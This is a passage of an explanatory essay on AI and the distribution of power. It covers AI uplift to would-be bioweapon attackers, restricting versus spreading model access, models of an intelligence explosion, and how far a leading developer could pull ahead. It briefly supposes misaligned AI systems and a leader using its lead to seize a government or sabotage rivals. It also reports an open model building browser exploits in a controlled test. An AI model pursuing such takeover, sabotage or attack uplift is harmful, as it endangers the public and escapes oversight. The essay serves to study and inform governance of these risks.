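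Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he sets aside most of the objections to such surveillance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early draft, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A more basic difficulty is that the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, since the next invention could be a black ball however many harmless ones came before it. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to watch particular technologies closely, but a poor reason to build the Panopticon now, because whoever ran it could use it to find political opponents as easily as terrorists.

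### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

Biology is the field where this danger seems closest. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could raise this number by orders of magnitude. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack and a fraction *f* of them would want to, the expected number of people who are both able and willing is

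*N* × *f*.

If one person in a million would want to cause mass death, as Bostrom supposes, then a group of 30,000 people able to do it would contain an expected 0.03 who want to. If AI doubled the number of able people, the expected number would still be only 0.06, but a thousandfold increase would raise it to 30, so the size of AI's contribution matters a great deal. This calculation assumes that trained biologists are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, and it counts potential attackers rather than successful attacks.

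*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on that contribution. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety filters off, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

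Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of three tasks, so AI gave no significant advantage. It may have helped with smaller steps, since the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate of those without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

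So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Still, the pooled result is evidence against the idea that AI in mid-2025 made novices a thousand times more dangerous.

The trial does not show how much current AI would help, because participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and developers have released several generations since. It also tested novices, while a trained biologist can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. On the other hand, the participants received a fully equipped laboratory. A real plotter would have to find one and obtain the materials, which gives suppliers and police a chance to notice.

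### Attack and defence

In Bostrom's account, a dangerous invention leaves society vulnerable only until protection against it becomes good and cheap enough. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could work even if people eventually invent everything possible, because it would still matter which technologies came first.

Defenders can get ahead of attackers more easily in software than in biology. A software maker can search its own code before attackers do and copy one fix to millions of machines. Some of this advantage is lost in practice because owners have to install the fix, and many servers run old versions of PHP. In biology, vaccines have to reach people one at a time while the disease spreads by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of the coronavirus infected a quarter of the United States within 100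 days of its detection. An AI that is equally good at attack and defence could therefore make the internet safer and pandemics more likely.

### Why a criminal group is unlikely to rule

Governing requires much more than the ability to destroy. A ruler has to keep collecting taxes, settling disputes and holding off challengers across a whole territory. AI could replace some of the officials this requires and, with enough robots, some of the soldiers. But if a gang downloads an open-weight model, the police and the army can use the same model and run many more copies of it. If the gang stole a leading company's model, it would have better AI but still lack the data centres to compete with a state, and a large data centre is hard to hide.

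Criminals sometimes control territory. By 2024, armed gangs held most of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital. But they relied on guns rather than AI, and the Haitian state was already close to collapse. For AI-equipped criminals to rule a powerful country, its armed forces would first have to fail or join them.

The best argument for taking the possibility seriously is that criminals and rulers are sometimes the same people. The historian Tilly, who traced how rulers came to rely on their citizens, also compared early European states to protection rackets. A modern gang might also avoid fighting the state by bribing or blackmailing its officials, and AI could make both easier. However, the gang would then govern through people who already held office, so the result would look more like a seizure of power by insiders than a criminal conquest.

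Small groups could more easily change who holds power than take power themselves. After an attack that killed a million people, frightened voters might accept surveillance and emergency powers they had always refused. A president might keep those powers even after the attackers were all dead or in prison.

### Restricting AI or spreading it

Barak points out a trade-off between keeping powerful AI from terrorists and preventing a monopoly on it, and there is a strong case for each side.

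The case for restriction rests on the fact that one mistake can be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe research groups deciding separately whether to release an AI that could speed up medicine but might also help someone make a weapon. The least cautious group decides for everyone, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is

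1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If twenty groups each have an independent 5% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that at least one does is about 64%, and good judgment by the others would not help.

The case for spreading access is that restricting it also requires trust in the company or government that decides who may use the model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats new weapons and human takeover as parallel dangers. To prevent a takeover, it recommends keeping advanced AI available to many parties, within and across countries, and spreading data centres among democracies. Wide access also helps the people who defend ordinary systems. Much of the internet depends on small teams like PHP's, which could not afford to build a leading model and might never be on a company's list of trusted users.

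Giving "many parties" strong AI need not mean giving it to everyone, which eases the conflict between preventing coups and preventing terrorism. The danger of a coup depends largely on how many independent organisations have strong AI, and the danger of terrorism depends on how many individuals can use it for harm. Expanding access from one organisation to twenty greatly weakens a monopoly and adds few potential terrorists, provided that the law or their contracts stop all twenty from releasing the model. Expanding access from millions of users to everyone on Earth does much less to prevent a coup, but it gives access to the rare people who want to cause mass death.

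Governments can also restrict dangerous materials rather than AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines, and that some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. Such rules would leave general AI widely available. They are promising in biology, although Hendrycks and colleagues warn that small DNA-making machines could let buyers avoid this monitoring. The rules would be useless against a weapon made from common household materials.

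Another option is to give defenders strong models first and everyone else access later. PHP benefited from this when its developers used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to scan the code and an OpenAI system to check reports of flaws. The scan did not guarantee safety, since the PHP Foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz, rather than the scan, with revealing the full danger. AI also gave the team more work. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws but had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something it could not reproduce.

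Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can download comparable open-weight models, which may take just a few months. Defenders therefore need money and staff as well as early access. PHP has about as many contributors as before, while reports of flaws have increased, and Whittaker notes that large technology companies use the language without paying their share. If AI companies choose which defenders get access first, they gain influence over whose hospitals, banks and ministries are safe. A public agency would be more accountable, but it would have to choose within weeks.

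## The case that institutions shape what technology does

AI helped people find the flaws in PHP, but a small budget and a rule that required consensus delayed the repair for months. Some economists and computer scientists think technology usually works this way. They argue that an invention makes several outcomes possible, and that laws, employers and governments largely settle which one people get. If they are right, even very advanced AI would not by itself determine who holds power.

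### Who gained from Britain's factories

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a thousand years of history to argue that technology which makes workers more productive raises their pay only under two conditions. First, the technology has to create useful work for people as well as replacing them, so that employers want to hire. A machine that lets a mill make the same cloth with half the staff doubles output per worker, but gives the owner no reason to hire anyone or pay more. Second, workers and citizens need countervailing power, through unions, votes or the threat of unrest, to claim a share of the gains.

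One of their main cases is Britain in the industrial revolution. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Factory workers, many of them children, worked long hours and lived in filthy cities. They could do little about it because Parliament banned unions until 1824, employers could have workers jailed for leaving a job, and hardly any workers could vote.

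Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson partly credit newer technology, especially railways, which needed clerks, engineers and station staff. They also stress political change. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. It gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884 and gave unions a secure legal position in the 1870s.

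The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because wages began to catch up before most working men could vote. Allen attributes the change mainly to investment, which eventually grew enough to raise demand for labour. Political power probably didn't start the rise in wages on its own, but it better explains shorter hours and safer factories, which few employers would have offered unprompted.

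Technology also gave workers some of their power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research by van Noort arguing that manufacturing jobs make mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. The paper adds that democracies responded in the early twentieth century with social security and formal collective bargaining, which helped them hold off populist socialist movements. AI might instead reduce workers' power if companies stop needing the people who would strike. The British case is therefore good evidence that the same machines can serve people well or badly, but weaker evidence that workers would win again.

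Acemoglu also thinks people can choose which kind of AI to build. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticise the dominant vision of large autonomous systems that outperform people, because it tends to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite. They prefer AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. Such AI would help workers keep their bargaining power by keeping them useful, but people would have to demand it while they still have that power.

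### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have decades for this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Both changed society enormously, so "normal" doesn't mean minor, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that decides its own future, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

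Narayanan and Kapoor separate technical change into several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and companies then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a model can improve within months while its effects on the economy take decades. They expect people to stay in charge during this time and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. They offer this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

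Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces their new research organisation, STABL. They criticise two groups. The first includes many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle that organisations and regulators present, a view Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and so concentrate on slowing AI down. The second group takes the obstacles seriously but treats today's professions and rules as fixed, for instance when resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The "missing quadrant" consists of people who expect AI to be transformative and institutions to set the pace.

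Medicine is their example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If discovery takes *d* years and testing takes *c* years, and AI makes discovery *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

(*d* + *c*) / (*d*/*s* + *c*).

Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes four years and testing takes six. Making discovery a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten years to about six, a speedup of 1.7. Even instant discovery would hardly improve on that. If regulators also found a safe way to halve the testing time, the speedup would be 3.3. Kapoor and colleagues therefore start their analysis from a bottleneck and ask which rules and procedures people could improve.

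They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat these tests as models improve.

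Slow adoption across the economy offers less protection against a sudden concentration of power. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can change its research methods much faster, because most of the work happens on its computers and under one management. The secret lead that Cotra fears doesn't require anyone outside the company to adopt anything. A government could therefore lose control of one company while the country's hospitals, courts and offices ran much as before and employment barely changed.

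### Resilience and the governments it needs

Attackers can also skip the slow stages, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely first on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Measures to build it include rewards for people who report software flaws, better protection for schools and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

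Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. Years ago, automated tools that anyone could download surpassed people at finding certain software flaws. Yet the tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. They admit that the early internet was painful, since fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think earlier government investment might have reduced the damage.

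The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from people who might misuse it. This works to some extent for nuclear weapons, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that determined competitors can match the best models within months. To keep control for longer, a government would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could still make these controls ineffective and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

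Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions, but they support a higher burden of proof for any measure that acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Voluntary testing before release is much milder than those export restrictions and could give defenders time to prepare.

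Resilience is politically difficult, however, because legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local governments have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is poor at this kind of work, so the policy they prefer depends on abilities they think the government lacks. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and the restriction feels fair because it puts the burden on those who created the danger. Resilience also does little to restrain the government itself, since well-protected hospitals wouldn't stop a president who commanded a loyal robot army.

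### The narrow corridor

A government should be strong enough to protect people but not strong enough to oppress them. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between two kinds of state, which they name after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of the sovereign. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect rights, while a despotic Leviathan can keep order but suppresses society. A country stays in the corridor as long as the state and society grow stronger together. The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly favour one of them.

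Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could push a country towards despotism through cheap surveillance and strict enforcement of minor laws, which Davidson and colleagues also fear. Human drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police officers usually let them. Tesla's self-driving software learned this habit from human drivers and was recalled for it in 2022. Most people would find it draconian if the police were as strict with human drivers. Automatic enforcement might at least expose bad laws and lead legislators to repeal them.

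AGI could also weaken the state. It could help people build financial structures that no regulator understands, or invent convincing identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than officials could follow. Organisations built around AI might outperform public agencies so clearly that the state loses legitimacy. Electronic payments have already both strengthened and weakened state control. They have helped India suppress black markets, but cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

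Bullock and colleagues expect "artificial bureaucrats" to take over much of government's desk work, because a government that kept AI out of its offices would risk falling behind. This could make government fairer. The American tax agency audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because its software can handle only simple returns. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But someone would have to answer for an AI official's mistakes, and it might lack the loyalties that human officials bring to their work. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping meaningful human oversight, updating rules as the technology changes, and using privacy tools that let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest.

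The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody has measured how close a given country is to either edge. It also fits some AI futures badly. A government could become despotic towards its citizens while being helpless towards the company that runs its AI, and misaligned AI systems would belong to neither the state nor society. The idea is most useful as a test for new safeguards. For example, a powerful AI regulator is much safer if courts, legislators and journalists also gain the means to check it.

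### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

People are less likely to build such checks if they think the future is already settled. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan argues that the belief in inevitable superintelligence itself gives authority to those who build AI. Company leaders warn that superintelligence is dangerous but insist that someone will create it. When they say nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." The public then asks only who can be trusted to build it, and no longer whether anyone should. The companies present themselves as the responsible choice and use this role to justify huge investments, light regulation and concentrated control. The prediction also attracts money and researchers, which makes it more likely to come true.

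O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed. Altman returned, and the directors resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's stated duty to humanity gave way to investors' interests when the two conflicted. The episode also shows that a company's own institutions can be weak, since the board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

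Other critics describe the same pattern. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats AGI as a fiction that people present as an inevitable fact. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that portray AGI as the next stage of history. It finds that futures with slower development or different leadership "simply do not appear" in the essays, so the essays do not argue against them.

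O'Sullivan wants the public to make these choices. Workers could help decide how employers use AI to manage them, and citizens' assemblies could have real authority over police facial recognition. Governments or cooperatives could own important computing resources, and developers might have to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. People can decide whether the police should use a neural network without knowing how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

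The critique explains who gains from a prediction, but it can't show that the prediction is false. Long before today's AI companies existed, Turing and Vinge expected machines to surpass people. MIRI expects the same and wants governments to forbid building such machines, so belief in superintelligence doesn't always favour the builders. O'Sullivan also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI has refuted a conjecture that stood for 80 years. The critique is strongest as a warning to governments, which are unlikely to look for ways to steer AI if they assume that nobody can.

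### Dafoe's argument that competition forces adoption

Allan Dafoe gives the best argument against this line of thought. Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds advanced AI, but developed the argument as an academic in the early 2010s. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed that technology has no will of its own. Opponents of determinism often say that technology gives people new options without forcing them to take them. Dafoe's answer is that "military–economic competition" forces people to take them.

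The mechanism resembles natural selection. A group can ignore a new technology or use it as it likes, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. This can happen even if everyone dislikes the result. War is rarely needed, because leaders see the danger and adapt in advance. Scholars who study one invention closely find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both are right at the scale they study.

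Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa rulers, who governed for about 250 years. They restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far Japan really gave up firearms, but it fell far behind Western military technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan had been able to choose its own path only until a stronger country decided to interfere. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that being an island had helped Japan do so.

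Dafoe also cites Britain's electricity supply. Small local power systems suited the country's tradition of local democracy, but they eventually became too expensive and Britain adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, although Parliament had already voted for the grid in 1926, so the example is better evidence of pressure from cost than from war. That pressure was also milder than Perry's, since Parliament could have chosen to keep paying for local supply.

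How long a country can hold out depends on the size of the advantage it gives up. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that adopts a technology grows at a yearly rate *g*₁ while the other grows at *g*₀. The adopter will be twice as large after

ln 2 / ln((1 + *g*₁)/(1 + *g*₀)) years.

With invented growth rates of 5% and 2%, this takes about 24 years, which leaves time for several elections and a change of course. If AI raised the adopter's growth to 30%, it would take less than three years.

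Past technologies have usually left more time. *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity affected armed forces, finds that electrical innovations took many decades to spread through military branches. Armed forces benefited most when their country had a strong civilian base of electrical skills and industry. To get the full advantage of AI, an army might likewise need a whole economy that could use it. That would slow the selection Dafoe describes, unless AI could do most of the adapting itself.

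### When competition leaves a choice

Competition leaves institutions little choice when a technology gives a large advantage quickly, a hostile competitor can use it, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping an agreement not to use it. Military AI could meet all of these conditions. A parliament that banned it on principle might within a few years face an opponent it could not resist.

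Governments have more room to choose how to use a technology when the advantage it offers is small or their country is otherwise secure. They raced to build nuclear weapons, but several abandoned nuclear power without risking conquest. Wiblin observes that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, doesn't choose its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined, but notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

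Competition also pushes societies to adopt a technology more strongly than it determines how they share the benefits. Britain could hardly have remained an industrial power without factories, but it could have them with or without child labour. The same applies to AI safeguards. An army can keep a rule that two officials must approve an order if the rule only delays a peacetime operation by a few seconds. If the delay makes the army lose battles against faster machines, commanders will press to remove the rule. Institutions have the most freedom over safeguards that barely reduce speed or strength, so research that lets safeguards work with less of that sacrifice gives governments more choices.

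A law can change the terms of competition by binding every competitor. A mill owner who cut working hours on his own might have lost business to less generous rivals, but the 1847 act applied to all British textile mills, which removed much of the disadvantage of treating workers better. Governments can likewise bind all AI companies within their borders, but no parliament has authority over both the United States and China. Common rules between countries would require a treaty, and each side would need a way to detect cheating before it became dangerous.

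Choices also become harder to reverse once people have bought equipment and built expertise around them. Dafoe therefore advises societies to ask, before investing heavily in new infrastructure, whether it will make another path harder to take later. This is another reason for armies to buy AI from several suppliers from the start.

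## How fast AI could improve and how far one developer could pull ahead

Competition leaves institutions little choice when a technology quickly gives someone a large advantage, and people disagree about whether AI will do that. If AI research suddenly speeds up at one developer before the others, a misaligned system or a small group of people could become far stronger than everyone else before any court or parliament reacts. If progress is slow, or several developers stay close to each other, voters and competitors have more time to respond. Gradual disempowerment is an exception because it requires neither sudden progress nor a clear leader.

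*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice. People would still think and sleep at their usual speed, so it would be as if technology advanced at its normal pace but everyone was awake for only 100 minutes a day. If a parliament took a year to pass an AI law, the technology it was responding to would be as outdated as ten-year-old technology is today.

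### A simple model of self-improvement

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion has one variable. Let *C* be cumulative research, meaning all the AI research done so far, and suppose that AI now does this research by itself on a fixed stock of chips. In suitable units,

d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*r*.

Here *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research (*C*) doubles. Each doubling of *C* requires twice as much new research as the last, but better AI does the research faster, so each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

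The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Its last two columns compare a leader with a competitor that starts three months later and follows the same path.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Leader's *C* divided by competitor's, when the competitor starts | The same ratio, seven years after the leader starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 1.20 | 1.10 |
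| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 1.18 | 4.4 |

At *r* = 1.2, *C* would become infinite after about 7.7 years. No real quantity does that, and *r* must fall as researchers run out of improvements to find. For *r* above 1, the model therefore predicts a burst of progress but not how long it would last.

A head start grows if *r* is above the same threshold of 1 and shrinks if *r* is below it. In every row, the leader begins with about 1.2 times as much cumulative research as the other developer. The model leaves out any learning between the two developers, but in reality developers learn from each other when employees change jobs, researchers publish and spies steal secrets.

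Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how much a type of software has improved with how much work went into it. The research group Epoch AI did this for several types in *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024) and found values above 1 for some and below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last if *r* were 0.4, and about a sixth as long if it were 3.6.

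This range is too wide to show whether we should expect an explosion. Past data are also hard to interpret because researchers usually had more computing power each year. If some of the improvement came from bigger experiments, an estimate that credits all of it to research effort will be too high.

### Why chips and experiments could slow it down

AI researchers need to test their ideas, often by training models, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre might spend much of their time waiting for results.

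The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied both the feedback loop and its limits in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If *A* is the stock of ideas and *K* the stock of machines, and machines do all the research, new ideas appear at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *K* × *A*^*φ*,

where *φ* measures how much existing ideas help people or machines find new ones. With a fixed number of machines, growth runs away only if *φ* is above 1. But new ideas also make the economy more productive, and it can then build more machines. If *K* grows in proportion to *A*, any *φ* above 0 is enough. An explosion could therefore happen through chips and factories even if better software couldn't cause one alone, although building factories would probably make it slower.

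Aghion and colleagues also explain why automating most tasks may not be enough. If the remaining tasks are essential, growth depends on how fast they improve. A simple version has two inputs, thinking (*T*) and experiments (*E*), with research output equal to

(½*T*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The more negative *ρ* is, the harder it is to replace experiments with thinking. If *T* and *E* both start at 1 and AI then provides unlimited thinking, output can rise by a factor of at most 2^(−1/*ρ*). This limit is 2 if *ρ* is −1 and 32 if *ρ* is −0.2. A modest difference in how well thinking replaces experiments could therefore determine whether AI brings a useful productivity gain or an upheaval.

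In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour and compute can replace each other, using data from four AI developers for 2014 to 2024. In their first model, the two replaced each other easily. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, each was of little use without the other. How much compute limits AI progress therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI might help them do so, and an algorithm that halves the compute needed for training also lets them run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

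Much of AI's progress has come from growth in computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and improvements made after the main training run each contributed a roughly threefold gain a year. Together, these multiply to about 40-fold progress a year, of which compute accounts for about 41% on a logarithmic scale. If AI made the other two sources of progress ten times faster while compute grew as before, total progress would be about 6.3 times as fast.

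The supply of chips may not keep up with demand. In January 2026, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said that shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how quickly AI could scale (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). The article suggests that these shortages might act as natural guardrails. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that demand from AI systems could make compute more than ten times as expensive.

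Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. They also report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If compute is the main bottleneck, an American company might find it hard to get far ahead of its American competitors, but the United States could keep a large lead over China.

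### How three months could become thirty

Suppose two developers are three months apart when the leader automates its research, and that progress then becomes ten times as fast. By the time the competitor reaches the same point, the leader has made

3 months × 10 = 30 months

of progress at the earlier pace. This is the arithmetic behind Cotra's worry about small leads. If only algorithms sped up tenfold and compute kept growing as before, the estimate of 6.3 above would give a lead of about 19 months. With no speedup at all, it would stay at three.

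If the competitor automates its research three months later and gets the same speedup, it will reach the leader's current position three months after the leader did. By then the leader will have advanced further, but its advantage will shrink if progress slows again. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to do something its competitors can't reverse, such as gaining control of a government or sabotaging their research. The leader could also spend those three months on safety, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

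If research speeds up to ten times its normal pace over five years, governments will see the first effects long before a three-month lead equals 30 months of research at the normal pace. If the same speedup takes one summer, they may not learn about it until the leading developer has already won.

### What AI did for AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some leading developers, but the evidence that this had greatly sped up their research was weak. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some people see AI's growing role as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration that humans may struggle to understand or control, while others see the systems as very good but ordinary software tools.

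Google DeepMind published evidence for the more cautious interpretation in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The technology site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, but the company attributed this to greater computing power and organisational investment.

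The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the same report. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The term usually means that AI helps to build its own successors. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) attributes his remarks, which also covered the faster pace of releases, to a *Financial Times* report. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks.

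The October and November statements can both be true. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.3/5), or about 1.3. Employees would notice this every day, but it might be hard to detect in an index that also rises because of new chips. Frequent releases can reflect a decision to publish smaller improvements sooner. The October finding is better evidence about the overall pace because it concerns the whole research process.

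Companies also have a financial reason to emphasise self-improvement. According to The Next Web, Sekhon, DeepMind's strategy chief, justified spending on data centres by comparing AI that builds better AI to steam engines that built the next steam engines. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, expected to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. Sekhon's comparison is an argument for investment and doesn't measure how much research has sped up.

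Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed all of them. The group later built a larger test with tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. This test used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

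Epoch then tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are serious weaknesses in a researcher, because research requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

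The test is small, and designing a chart for Epoch differs from training a better model. AI has also improved very quickly at tasks with a clear measure of success. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. Much AI research has such measures, since a researcher can check whether a change makes training cheaper. AI might therefore automate a large part of AI research before it can do all the work of a small research group.

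### How close the competitors were

The gap between closed and open-weight models is one measure of a lead, because other developers can download open-weight models and build on them. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the score of each leading open model and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

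These lags rise between releases and fall when a new open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights, and Raschka measured the lag 29 days later. Earlier open models had similar lags at release, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025. The leading closed models improved greatly over this period, but open models did not fall further behind in time.

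Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capabilities index since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model was six to seven months behind in October. In a controlled test by Epoch, that model, GLM-5.3, still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that users had not yet received.

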